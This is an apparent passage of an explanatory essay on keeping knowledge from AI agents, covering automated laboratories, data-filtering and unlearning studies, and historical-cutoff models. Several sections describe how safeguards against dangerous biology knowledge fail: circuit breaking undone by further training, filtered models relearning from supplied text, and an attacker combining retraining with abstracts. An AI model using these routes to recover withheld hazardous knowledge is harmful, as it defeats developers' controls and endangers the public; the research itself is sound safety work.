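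Current contexts are too small for six months of work. Two million tokens spread over 125 working days is 16,000 a day, which a coding agent can use up by reading a few files. But contexts have been growing, and in tests by Asawa and colleagues, keeping the full history in context beat every dedicated memory system. Those tests did not include a system that updated its weights, so the strongest direct comparison is by Wang and colleagues, who found that weight updates clearly beat stored memory only when several users shared a model. That fits Patel's point about pooling experience, though the pooled experience in that study consisted of three stylistic preferences.

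### When an audit of the training data expires

An audit of the training data shows what a system could have learned from that data before its release. At Cursor's fastest pace, a company could release about 1,750 more versions in a year. Filtering before training cannot remove a document that a user pastes in later or a result that the agent finds by experiment.

A reviewer can read a stored memory but may still miss what it implies. Suppose an agent's playbook contains three separate entries: 0.25 m, 1.0 s; 1 m, 2.0 s; and 2.25 m, 3.0 s. None of them mentions a law, and a search for "pendulum" finds nothing, but together they show that a pendulum's period is proportional to the square root of its length. Different models can also share a context, which Zhang and colleagues consider an advantage. An agent with unrestricted inputs could therefore write a playbook for one whose designers had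 carefully filtered its training data.

When learning changes an agent's weights, developers have to test its behavior after every update. The tests that Jackson and colleagues describe detect skills that have got worse. To enforce an input restriction, developers would have to check whether the score on the excluded subject has risen. They would also have to compare each version with the original release as well as the previous version, because if the test allows a rise of one percentage point per update, 50 acceptable updates could take a model's score from 10 per cent to 60.

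In *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids*, Nguyen, Raha and colleagues (2026) recommend something similar for robots, where a bad update can injure someone. Every proposed change would have to pass a safety check before taking effect, and evaluators would assess the robot throughout its working life instead of certifying one version. Their survey found that developers increasingly put changes into small, removable modules, but that existing systems do not explicitly guarantee that an update will preserve safety-critical abilities.

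Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* lists rollback among the things companies need before they let a deployed model change routinely, along with protection against poisoned data and a record of what changed. A memory entry is easy to roll back because someone can delete it. Rollback is harder if the system has already trained on the entry, as a method like Google's would do on a schedule, because deleting the entry leaves the knowledge in the weights. Unless the developers kept that update in a separate module, they would have to return to an earlier version of the model and lose everything useful it had learned since.

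## Case reports from automated laboratories

The agents described so far got most of their feedback from software, which can run a test in a fraction of a second and repeat it for almost nothing. An agent in a laboratory has to wait for cells to grow or powders to react, and every attempt uses up material, but it can get results that exist in no dataset. OpenAI points out in *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) that, unlike in biology, people can often evaluate ideas in mathematics and physics without touching the physical world.

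### A robot that weighed the cost of each experiment

In the early 2000s, Ross King's group at the University of Wales, Aberystwyth, built the Robot Scientist, which ran its own experiments on baker's yeast. Yeast makes certain amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, in a series of chemical steps. Each step needs its own enzyme, and a gene carries the instructions for that enzyme. A strain that lacks one of these genes cannot complete one of the steps, and it grows only if it receives a substance from later in the series. Testing which substances restore growth therefore helps identify the step that the missing gene controls.

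King (2005), in *The Robot Scientist Project*, describes the system as a repeating cycle:

1. Software generates hypotheses that could explain the observations so far, such as "this gene controls the fourth step".
2. It chooses an experiment that could tell some of these hypotheses apart.
3. A laboratory robot performs the experiment.
4. The software discards every hypothesis that the result contradicts and starts again with the rest.

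The second step has to balance price against information. In simplified form, the software estimates for each possible experiment

expected cost = C + c[pJ₁ + (1 − p)J₀].

Here C is the price of the experiment, c the average price of a later one, and p the probability that the yeast grows. J₁ estimates how many more experiments the system would need if the yeast grew, and J₀ how many if it did not. The software chooses the experiment with the lowest total.

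Suppose, with invented prices, that eight hypotheses are equally likely. A £10 experiment can test one of them, and a £12 experiment can split them four against four. After the £12 experiment, the system would need two more at an average of £11 each, for a total of £34. The £10 experiment has a one-in-eight chance of ending the search. Otherwise, seven hypotheses remain and the system would need about 2.8 more experiments at the same average price, so the expected total is about £37. The £12 experiment is therefore the better choice, but the £10 one would be better if the other cost £20.

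The group tested this method in *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (2004). The method cost about a third as much as always choosing the cheapest experiment and about a hundredth as much as choosing at random, and it was competitive with people doing the same task. Random choice is wasteful because it picks expensive chemicals as readily as cheap ones and often picks experiments for which all the remaining hypotheses predict the same result.

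Biologists already knew the answers. The group had built a detailed logical model of the pathway, and the robot had to reconstruct parts of it. The study is a real version of the pendulum in the locked room, since the robot recovered known facts by experiment without being told them, though it also had the rest of the model to reason from. In Innovations Report's *World's first “robot scientist” proves a major success in the lab* (2004), King says that the robot worked "under our supervision" and that the problems were relatively simple.

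### Adam and the missing genes

King's next robot, Adam, looked for facts missing from the biological databases. It studied orphan enzymes, which biologists believe yeast has but whose genes they have not identified. According to The Kurzweil Library's *Robotic Scientists Make First Discoveries* (2009), Adam proposed 20 hypotheses about the genes for 13 of these enzymes. To test them, it selected mutant strains from a collection, incubated them and measured how fast they grew. Discover's *I, for One, Welcome Our New Robot Scientist Overlords* counts 12 small discoveries, which King described as modest but real.

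*The Automation of Science* (King, Rowland and colleagues, 2009) confirmed the robot Adam's conclusions with manual experiments. The manual check matters because a fault in the robot, such as a contaminated tray or a badly calibrated sensor, could produce the same false result each time it repeated an experiment.

People had supplied a lot beforehand. Discover mentions a freezer full of yeast strains and a database of the yeast's genes and enzymes, which the group had stopped updating in October 2006. According to the University of Cambridge, two of its biologists, Stephen Oliver and Pınar Pir, helped build the model of yeast metabolism that Adam used as background knowledge. They also designed the basic format of the experiments, including the growth conditions, while Adam chose which gene to test and with which strains. The two biologists later investigated why human scientists had failed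 to connect these genes to the enzymes.

A designer could have kept Adam from learning about these genes by leaving the relevant strains out of the freezer. Removing the answers from its database would not have worked, because the database did not contain them.

### The A-Lab and its disputed materials

The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory makes inorganic powders, such as oxides and phosphates. Scientists have used computers to predict hundreds of thousands of new materials, but finding out whether anyone can make them is slow. According to Berkeley Lab's *Meet the Autonomous Lab of the Future* (2023), the A-Lab can process 50 to 100 times as many samples as a person.

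In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) reported that the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. The targets came from calculations by Google DeepMind and the Materials Project, a public database. The system planned its attempts using published results, machine learning and active learning. Chemistry World reported that it ran 21 experiments a day.

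The dispute is about how the system determined what it had made. It identified each powder by X-ray diffraction. A crystal scatters X-rays strongly at certain angles, which depend on the distance d between its layers of atoms:

λ = 2d sin θ,

where λ is the wavelength and 2θ is the angle through which the X-rays turn. With a wavelength of 0.154 nanometres and layers 0.40 nanometres apart, there is a peak at about 22 degrees. Each crystal structure produces its own pattern of peaks. In a step called refinement, software adjusts a model of the crystal until the calculated pattern fits the measured one.

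Different materials can have very similar X-ray diffraction patterns. For example, a target material might have alternating layers of two metals, while a known material has the same metals mixed at random. The random structure repeats every 0.40 nanometres and the layered one every 0.80 nanometres, which adds a peak at about 11 degrees. If that extra peak is weak and the others nearly coincide, software that mainly fits the strong peaks could report the target when the robot has made the known material.

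Soon after the A-Lab paper was published, Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, said it had "very serious problems" with its experimental analysis. Leslie Schoop of Princeton University offered to work with him on a fuller critique. In the resulting paper, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They examined 43 claimed materials, two more than the A-Lab paper's abstract counts. They argued that automated refinement was not yet reliable, and that predictions often ignore the random mixing of elements, so a supposedly new compound may be a known one whose atoms are not arranged as predicted.

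Gerbrand Ceder, one of the paper's senior researchers, replied for his group, according to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*. He presented further evidence that the products contained the right ingredients, but conceded that "a human can perform a higher-quality [XRD] refinement on these samples". He also said the paper had aimed to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. The evidence about ingredients doesn't answer the main criticism, because a known material with its atoms mixed at random can contain the same elements in the same proportions as the target. The paper was later corrected, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*

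A little arithmetic shows why a success rate means so little without a reliable measurement. Let s be the share of attempts that really produce a new material. Suppose the analysis accepts a real success with probability t and mistakes a failure for a success with probability f. The laboratory will report a success rate of

st + (1 − s)f.

The A-Lab reported making 41 of its 58 target materials, or about 71 per cent. A laboratory would report the same rate if it analysed its products perfectly and succeeded 71 per cent of the time, or if it never made anything new but mistook 71 per cent of its failures for successes. Having a specialist examine the powders with better instruments would show which case applied, but running the same robots for another year would not.

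Bad measurements do more damage when the system also chooses the next experiment. If it records a failure as a success, it has no reason to try that target again, and it may use the faulty recipe for similar targets. X-ray analysis was the A-Lab's verifier, and an automated experimenter can't learn distinctions that its verifier misses. According to Scientific American, the A-Lab now has a custom AI agent that interprets results and proposes the next round of experiments. This makes the quality of those results even more important.

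### GPT-5 and 36,000 protein mixtures

OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company with a robotic laboratory that customers can operate remotely, had a language model choose experiments. Their paper, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, concerns cell-free protein synthesis, in which scientists make proteins with the working parts of cells instead of whole living cells. The aim was to find a mixture of ingredients that would lower the cost per gram of protein.

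GPT-5 proposed mixtures, robots prepared them and measured how much protein each one made, and GPT-5 interpreted the data and proposed the next batch. *GPT-5 Reduces Cell-Free Protein Synthesis Costs by 40%* reports six rounds of experiments, with more than 36,000 different mixtures tested on 580 plates. The project took six months, according to R&D World. The cost of ingredients for one gram of protein fell from a previous record of $698 to $422, as SynBioBeta reports, while protein per litre rose by 27 per cent.

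The extra protein explains only part of the saving. If the price of a litre of the mixture had stayed the same, 27 per cent more protein would have reduced the cost per gram by about 21 per cent. For the reduction to reach 40 per cent, a litre must also have become about 23 per cent cheaper, assuming both figures describe the same mixture.

GPT-5 chose the compositions, analysed the data and formed new hypotheses. People chose the goal, the production method, the machines and the protein, a standard green fluorescent protein. Because this protein glows, a robot can estimate how much there is by measuring light. The model therefore had a fast and fairly direct verifier, unlike the A-Lab, which had to interpret a complicated pattern to determine whether it had succeeded.

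R&D World suggests that this may be one of the most concrete demonstrations so far of autonomous science with AI, while The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* calls the results measurable but the limitations significant. A cheaper mixture is good evidence that the whole set-up works, but weaker evidence that GPT-5's choices were responsible, because anyone who tests 36,000 mixtures has a good chance of finding an improvement. To isolate the effect of GPT-5's choices, researchers would have to run a random search and a conventional optimisation program on the same robots with the same number of mixtures. The 2004 yeast study made a similar comparison.

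Testing so many mixtures also tends to make the best one look better than it is. If all 36,000 were equally good and each measurement had a random error of about 10 per cent, the top-scoring mixture would appear to make roughly 40 per cent more protein than average. Researchers can correct for this by measuring that mixture again several times and judging it by the repeats.

The number of rounds limits adaptation too, since a model with six rounds has only five chances to use earlier results. In the rod example from active-learning theory, a learner that tests one rod at a time needs ten tests, and one limited to two rounds needs about 62. The extra tests are practical for robots that run thousands of mixtures in parallel, but not for a laboratory whose tests are slow or expensive.

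Success with one protein may not carry over to another. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes a campaign in which Claude models designed proteins to attach to 15 targets, with little human involvement after the first instructions. More than 20 per cent of the designs worked overall, but the rate ranged from 90 per cent on some targets to zero on others, so a test on only one target could have been misleading. Two outside laboratories tested the designs, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, although Anthropic published the results itself.

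Other groups have combined AI with laboratory robots for similar work. The US Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence (AI), Synthetic Biology, and Robotics Combine to Improve Enzymes* (2026) describes a University of Illinois system that scientists can use to improve industrial enzymes.

### An enzyme system with a disputed origin

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that its model had made a biological discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that scientists adapted to edit genes. Biologists first noticed it as an odd pattern of repeats in bacterial DNA.

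Anthropic told Claude to search public DNA databases for interesting reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) reports that about 950 copies of the agent examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes in 21 hours. They narrowed some 3,500 candidate systems to 20. One agent noticed a row of evenly spaced repeats next to an enzyme gene in viruses that infect bacteria. It counted the repeats, measured the gaps and searched the literature for earlier descriptions. Laboratory tests then showed that the repeats produce a series of distinct short RNAs, as CRISPR repeats do.

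Anthropic named the system ART. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* explains that the enzyme was already known. The company claims only that Claude was apparently the first to recognise the repeats and a second, mysterious protein as parts of a larger system. Nobody yet knows what ART does. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, other scientists have not yet reviewed the paper, and human scientists performed all the experiments. The agents searched existing data, so this case is closer to calculation and reading than to experiment.

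Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then questioned whether Claude had made the discovery independently. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times report, he says his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched the team's work. In The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, a Russian summary of the same report, he says that he first found the enzymes in 2022, and that his group identified the associated RNAs more than a year ago from the same experimental data that Claude supposedly found by itself. He had uploaded drafts of his thesis and of papers about the enzymes to Claude, and he worries that Anthropic used them to train later models.

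Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biology team had no access to those conversations. If this is true, Mestre's drafts could not have reached the agents by the route he fears, but outsiders can't verify Anthropic's statements from the announcement. The match between the two findings proves little either way, because two groups studying the same public data can easily notice the same pattern. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also said that a Stanford University team had independently described a comparable but distinct system.

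Anthropic could provide better evidence by letting outside experts examine the agents' logs and the records of what went into the training data. Researchers could also repeat the search with a model whose training ended before Mestre uploaded anything, as others have built models with historical cutoffs. If that model found the repeats, his drafts would not have been necessary for the discovery. A failure would be harder to interpret, because an older model might also be weaker.

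Either account would be a problem for anyone trying to restrict what a model knows. If Mestre's suspicion is right, the knowledge came from private drafts, and no review of published documents could have detected it. If Anthropic is right, the agents worked out an unpublished finding from raw sequences, so a filter for published papers describing ART would have had nothing to remove.

### What holds back a laboratory agent

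An agent can learn only from the experiments that its equipment allows. The robots at Ginkgo, for example, could mix only the ingredients in stock. Designers can therefore enforce an input restriction physically, by locking away other ingredients. But even a short list of ingredients permits many combinations. If an agent can include or leave out each of 20 ingredients, it has 1,048,576 possible mixtures, about 29 times as many as GPT-5 tested. People who approve the ingredients one by one will not have considered most of these mixtures.

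Speed is a tighter limit. At the A-Lab's pace of 21 experiments a day, trying all those mixtures would take about 137 years. Adam would need almost three years at 1,000 experiments a day, a BBC figure repeated in *Adam and Eve, Can a Robot Replace a Scientist?* (Ou, 2009). A more capable model can choose better experiments and so need fewer, but it can't make yeast grow faster. This supports Silver and Sutton's suggestion that physical experience may act as a brake, although adding more robots to laboratories weakens it.

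Instruments limit an agent less visibly, because the agent may not notice what they miss. Growth measurements can show that a yeast strain needs a certain nutrient without showing which molecule inside the cell is responsible. An agent with a light sensor can find the best mixture for a glowing protein but can't measure a protein that doesn't glow. A weak instrument may also give the agent false beliefs, as the A-Lab shows.

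Human handling slows the work further. Even a highly automated laboratory needs people to stock supplies and repair machines, and at Anthropic people still perform every experiment. They are also a safeguard, because scientists can refuse to perform an experiment. That safeguard may not last. The Insider reports that Anthropic is studying whether AI can control laboratory robots with minimal human participation, and Amodei has not ruled out letting Claude operate equipment with appropriate safeguards.

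The evidence about all these systems comes mainly from the people who built them, and companies have little reason to announce a project that found nothing. Szymanski and colleagues reported and analysed the A-Lab's 17 failures, which makes their paper more informative than a list of successes. Outside specialists could then inspect the diffraction data and dispute the claimed successes. A convincing test of the newer language-model systems would compare the model with random search and human experts on several proteins or materials, using the same robots and budget. An independent laboratory would measure the products without knowing who or what had chosen them.

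## What happens when knowledge is withheld from a model

The dispute over Anthropic's enzyme system was about what the model had already read, which outsiders couldn't check. In *The Refutability Gap*, Mossel sees the same problem in recent claims that language models have derived new science. Because the training data is secret and unsearchable, nobody can confirm that a finding is new. Researchers can avoid this problem by withholding a subject from a model and then testing what the model can do.

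### Filtering out documents

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without documents about potentially dangerous biology. To measure the effect safely, they used questions about related but harmless knowledge. Their full filter has three steps:

1. A large language model lists key terms from about 24,000 documents on the excluded subject.
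2. A program searches all the training data and keeps every document that contains fewer than two of these terms. About 92 per cent of documents pass.
3. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, reads the rest and removes those it judges to be on the subject.

The classifier processes so few documents that it adds less than 1 per cent to the computation needed for training. O'Brien and colleagues also tried a stronger filter that skips the third step and removes every document the search flags, which is 8 to 9 per cent of the data. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) report that the filter catches 98 per cent of the targeted material, but that only 44 per cent of what it removes is on target; the rest is harmless. If a collection held a million documents on the subject, the filter would miss about 20,000.

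Measuring what the models knew was harder than expected. On the standard four-option test, a program that always picked the longest answer would score 46 per cent. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a second format in which the model rates each answer separately and can't compare them. The filtered models did no better than chance in that format. Their scores on tests of common sense, reading and knowledge outside biology did not decline.

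O'Brien and colleagues also trained the finished models on 305 million tokens of text about the excluded subject, and the filtered models substantially resisted learning it throughout the 10,000 steps. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. One such safeguard, *circuit breaking*, leaves the knowledge in the weights and scrambles the internal activity that would express it. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking, while the filtered models stayed as ignorant as before.

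Filtering did not stop the models from using information supplied in the context. O'Brien and colleagues had another model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and both filtered and unfiltered models answered well when given the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking did block this, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the abstract. The questions were meant to be trivial for anyone who had the abstract, so the test shows that a filtered model can answer simple questions from a text on the subject, not that it could carry out a long project in a field it wasn't trained on.

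The researchers point out that a company that keeps its weights private could use this weakness by filtering the subject out of the weights and connecting a database on that subject only for trusted users.

The researchers also tried to replace knowledge with falsehoods by adding rewritten documents full of wrong biology. This did little to suppress the knowledge, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that biology-like text helped the models guess better on the tests. This suggests to designers that adding false information is a riskier way to keep knowledge from a model than leaving information out.

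### Filtering words and isolating knowledge

When a useful page contains one forbidden paragraph, a document filter must either keep the whole page or discard it. Keeping the page is risky because models can learn from fragments. GPT-2's developers trained it on English pages, but it picked up some French from the occasional quoted phrase.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filter training data token by token. They tried to remove a model's medical knowledge while keeping its knowledge of biology, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. A classifier labels each token, and the medical ones are handled in one of two ways. With *loss masking*, the model still reads them but isn't trained to predict them. With *removal*, a blank marker also replaces them in the text. If a traveller's memoir mentioned a fever and its treatment,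 the filter would affect only those few words, and the model would still learn from the rest.

For the same loss of biology knowledge, filtering tokens removed more medical knowledge than filtering documents. Rathi and Radford measured this by comparing each filtered model with unfiltered models trained with less computing power. With token filtering, their largest model (1.8 billion parameters) predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. On two medical examinations, the filtered models scored around chance, and their free answers to health questions were about a tenth as likely to be correct.

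The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as the models grew. This is reassuring, since one might expect larger models to be better at learning a subject from the little that remains after filtering. But the models ranged only from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and the trend might not hold for the largest systems. Filtering also slowed the learning of medicine by a factor of 7,000 but did not prevent it. That factor applies to learning from the data the filter left behind, and doesn't measure how fast a model would learn from a patient or a textbook.

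Shilov and colleagues start from the assumption that some labels will always be wrong. They reserve a small part of the network for the unwanted subject and switch it off at the end. During training, the treatment of each text depends on its label:

- **Text on the unwanted subject** changes only the reserved part.
- **Text that is clearly about something else** trains the model with the reserved part switched off, so the rest learns to work alone.
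- **Text with an uncertain label** trains the whole network in the usual way.

An ordinary filter misses unlabelled text on the unwanted subject, so the model still learns from it. In this scheme, such text mostly changes the reserved part of the model, which already handles that subject. As that part handles more of the subject, later text on it becomes more likely to change that part too. In a test with stories in English and Spanish, the method still removed the model's knowledge of Spanish when many Spanish stories were unlabelled, whereas data filtering became much less effective once it missed even a few.

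Shilov and colleagues then tried to remove knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. For any given level of general ability, their method left less biology than filtering did, and it needed about 6 per cent more computing to reach that level. They also measured how much biology text it took to bring the model's biology back to an ordinary model's level. A model whose knowledge had been suppressed after training needed 13 million tokens. A model trained without biology articles needed 85 million, and one trained without medicine, chemistry and earth science articles as well needed 92 million. Shilov and colleagues' method also took 92 million, so it slowed relearning no more than the broader filtering did. Its advantages are that it tolerates bad labels and preserves more knowledge of neighbouring subjects.

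These figures also show a limit of the filtering that O'Brien and colleagues studied. Filtering withholds knowledge from a model but leaves its ability to learn, so at least a small model can relearn the subject given enough text. The two studies used different models and measures, so the 92 million tokens in one and the 305 million in the other don't contradict each other. In both studies, however, people supplied the missing text, and the models had no way to learn about the subject on their own.

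### Models that have read only old books

Filtering training data by date withholds every later discovery at once, which makes it possible to test whether a model can go beyond its data by reasoning. Antena 3's *Șeful Google DeepMind face o predicție terifiantă* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed such a test at a summit in New Delhi and called it the Einstein test. Developers would train an AI on all human knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Hassabis said current systems could not produce hypotheses of that kind.

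The cutoff year determines how much the model has to discover. Einstein published the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent in 1907, and in 1911 he used it to predict that gravity bends light. A model given everything published through 1911 would start with his main physical insight and have to find the mathematics, while a model with a 1906 cutoff would have to find both.

Hla has tried something similar with GPT-1900, a 3.3-billion-parameter model trained on 22 billion tokens of mostly pre-1900 text. Hla's *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes a version that was rewarded for reasoning about observations nineteenth-century physics could not explain, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. Some of its answers came close to quantum ideas, but most failed.

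Even the near-misses are hard to interpret, because modern knowledge may have reached the model in several ways. According to *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the project's standard base model "includes some post-1900 data", which is why Hla also made a stricter version. The conversational training used answers that modern language models wrote freely. Someone who knew the modern theory also chose which observations to present, whereas a physicist in 1900 faced hundreds of small puzzles and had no list of the few that would overturn physics. If the rewards also depended on the modern answer, each one gave the model a little information about it.

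Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, present a larger model, with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of text from before 1931. They taught it to converse without using modern chat transcripts. But Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, report that talkie can name the man who was American president in 1936. That could conceivably be a good guess, since Franklin Roosevelt was already governor of New York in 1930.

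Luo and colleagues built a model, TypewriterLM, with more protection against such leaks. It has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of English published between 1700 and 1913. They removed library stamps, web addresses and modern editorial notes from the text. They taught the model to follow instructions using only answers whose words came from an old source text, apart from a short list of words such as "the" and "this".

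They then asked several historical models about events before and after their cutoffs. In the table, an answer counts as correct if it added accurate information about the event, even if the year was wrong.

| Model | Parameters | Cutoff | Earlier events recalled | Later events recalled |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
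| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 0.34 billion | 1899 | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1.2 billion | 1875 | 0.5% | 0.0% |

The lowest-ranked models show the least contamination mainly because they recall almost nothing. Leaked information can be detected only if a model is good enough to repeat it, so testing better models may reveal more contamination in the same data.

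Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to periodicals that the library catalogue dated by the year the series began. A 1960s volume of a journal founded in 1890 could therefore enter the training data. For the Einstein test, one misdated volume of a physics journal could give away the answer. Filtering by subject carries the same risk, because mislabelled documents can get through.

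### Whether failure shows a missing kind of reasoning

Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that language models would fail the Einstein test more because of their structure than their size. He divides reasoning into three kinds. *Deduction* applies a rule to a case to predict the result. *Induction* infers a rule from many cases and results. *Abduction* proposes a cause or a new rule to explain a surprising result. He thinks that language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but that their structure prevents abduction.

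General relativity is Zahavy's main example because Einstein had so little data to generalise from. Experiments had already confirmed to about one part in a billion that a body's weight is proportional to its inertia. The only known anomaly in Newton's theory was a tiny drift in Mercury's orbit, and astronomers had tried to explain it with an undiscovered planet. A system that learned only by reducing its errors would have had almost no error left to reduce. Einstein instead imagined physical situations and turned what he saw in them into axioms. Zahavy accepts that a language model could plausibly do the deductions if someone gave it those axioms, but he thinks an AI could find them itself only if it had a world model that can simulate physical experience.

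This argument is weakest in its definition of abduction. Language models already practise the narrow form, finding a case from a rule and a result, in Absolute Zero's abduction task. So the argument depends on the other form, inventing a new rule. The best systems do something close to that when they work out the rules of the ARC-AGI-3 games, but those rules combine familiar notions such as objects and colours, whereas Einstein had to change the notion of time. That may be a difference in kind, as Zahavy believes, or only a very large difference in difficulty, and one historical example isn't enough to tell which.

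The failures of historical models don't settle whether language models can make abductive leaps either, because these models are weak at much easier tasks. On a set of difficult school science questions, TypewriterLM scored 27.9 per cent, where guessing would score about 25. Qwen3-4B, a smaller modern model, scored 51.6. Old-fashioned language explains part of such gaps. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a test of common sense in the style of the 1800s, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36 to 40 per cent and Qwen's fell from 66 to 54. But a model that struggles with school science would not discover relativity even if language models can make such leaps. More data would probably help, but text from before 1914 is limited.

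The models also couldn't run experiments. This matters less for general relativity, which Einstein developed mostly from published results, than for quantum theory. Max Planck found his formula for the radiation of hot bodies in 1900 using new laboratory measurements. GPT-1900 received descriptions of experimental results but couldn't get new measurements to find out which of its explanations were wrong. The historical models therefore test whether a small passive learner can reason beyond its data, which is much harder than the task an agent with a laboratory would face.

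Much older programs could recover physical laws when given the right measurements. Science Focus' *Would a modern computer be able to derive the equation E=mc2* describes a 2009 program that derived laws of motion, including Newton's second law, from data on a swinging pendulum. Researchers at Cornell University had chosen the pendulum and recorded its movement, so the program needed no written knowledge and little creativity.

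### Removing a result and asking for it back

Yang (2025), in *Unlearning as Ablation*, proposes a more controlled test than a historical cutoff. Researchers would take a modern model, remove one result and see whether the model could derive it again. The name comes from ablation experiments, in which scientists remove a part of a system to find out what it does. For a result T, the procedure is:

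1. List the *forget-closure* of T, which includes every statement and paraphrase of T, the intermediate results that lead to it, and the chains of reasoning that reach it indirectly.
2. Remove all of this from the model's weights, not just from its answers.
3. Check for remnants with reworded questions, by examining internal activity, and by seeing whether a little retraining brings T back.
4. Give the model permitted axioms and tools and ask it to derive T.
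5. Have an outside verifier check the answer.

One of Yang's examples is the Knuth–Morris–Pratt algorithm, a fast way to search for a word in a text. After knowledge of the algorithm was removed, the model would have to invent an efficient search method, and hidden tests would check whether the method worked and how fast it ran. The model would keep its general ability, which the historical models never had, and the researchers would know exactly what knowledge was missing.

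An easier alternative is to leave the knowledge in the model and disguise the question. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues restate known discoveries as puzzles without the field's vocabulary. But a model might still recognise the discovery, so it could succeed from memory. Yang's design rules this out if it successfully removes the knowledge.

That condition is hard to meet. Methods that remove knowledge from a trained model are the least resistant to retraining. In Shilov and colleagues' comparison, retraining on 13 million tokens was enough to restore the removed knowledge. A model that seemed to derive the result might therefore have recovered a suppressed memory. Training the model on filtered data from the start would be safer, but it costs far more.

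The forget-closure also has no natural boundary. If T is a theorem of arithmetic, for example, a closure containing everything that implies T would include the axioms of arithmetic. Researchers therefore have to decide how much to remove. If they remove only the knowledge closest to T, the model has just a short step to make, but if they remove much more, it may lose the ability to reason about the field at all. Repeating the test with different amounts removed would be more informative, because it would show how far back the model can start and still reach T. Yang reports no experiments.

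His test also covers only calculation with a verifier. No published study seems to have taken a language model that lacks a subject and let it investigate that subject by experiment. The pieces exist. O'Brien and colleagues have released matching models with and without their filter, and a simulated pendulum is easy to build. Researchers could give both kinds of model the same questions, with and without the apparatus, and calculate

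recovery = (F₁ − F₀) / (U₀ − F₀).

Here F₀ is the filtered model's score without the apparatus, F₁ is its score after experimenting, and U₀ is the unfiltered model's score without the apparatus. If these were 25, 70 and 85 per cent, experimenting would have restored 45 of the 60 percentage points lost to filtering, or three quarters.

Two controls would make the result much easier to interpret. The first would give a filtered model recordings of another agent's trials, to test whether choosing the experiments had helped. The second would make the simulated pendulum follow a false law, in which the period grows as the cube root of the length. An agent that reported this law must have measured it, whereas it would be remembering the true square-root law if it reported that instead. The second control works even on an unfiltered model, because no textbook contains the false law.

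### An audit of the withheld pendulum law

Until someone runs that experiment, designers have to judge a restriction by checking each way the agent could learn what is being withheld. For example, if they want an agent never to learn how a pendulum's period depends on its length, there are six ways it could learn this.

**Weights.** The filtering studies give good evidence that designers can remove what the training text states about pendulums, including stray remarks in novels and clock catalogues if they filter by token. But the agent could also derive the law, and it needs much less than Newtonian mechanics to do so. Suppose it knows only that the period T might depend on the length L, the mass m and the acceleration due to gravity g. It can write

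T = C · Lˣ · gʸ · mᶻ,

where C is a pure number. The left side is in seconds. Mass is in kilograms, which appear nowhere else, so z = 0. Gravity is in metres per second squared, so to get seconds y must be −½. The metres cancel only if x = ½. The period is therefore C√(L/g), and the agent has found the square root without solving an equation of motion. To close this path, designers would have to remove the habit of checking units as well as the chapter on pendulums. Shilov and colleagues' stricter filter, which removed chemistry and medicine to get rid of biology, gives an idea of the cost. No study has measured how often a filtered model derives what the filter removed.

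The most direct evidence is about information supplied in context, and it counts against the restriction. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could use the missing subject as soon as a passage about it appeared in the prompt. If a model had been kept from learning about grandfather clocks, one user could supply the knowledge by pasting in a page about them. Circuit breaking can reduce this danger, but ordinary further training undoes the protection.

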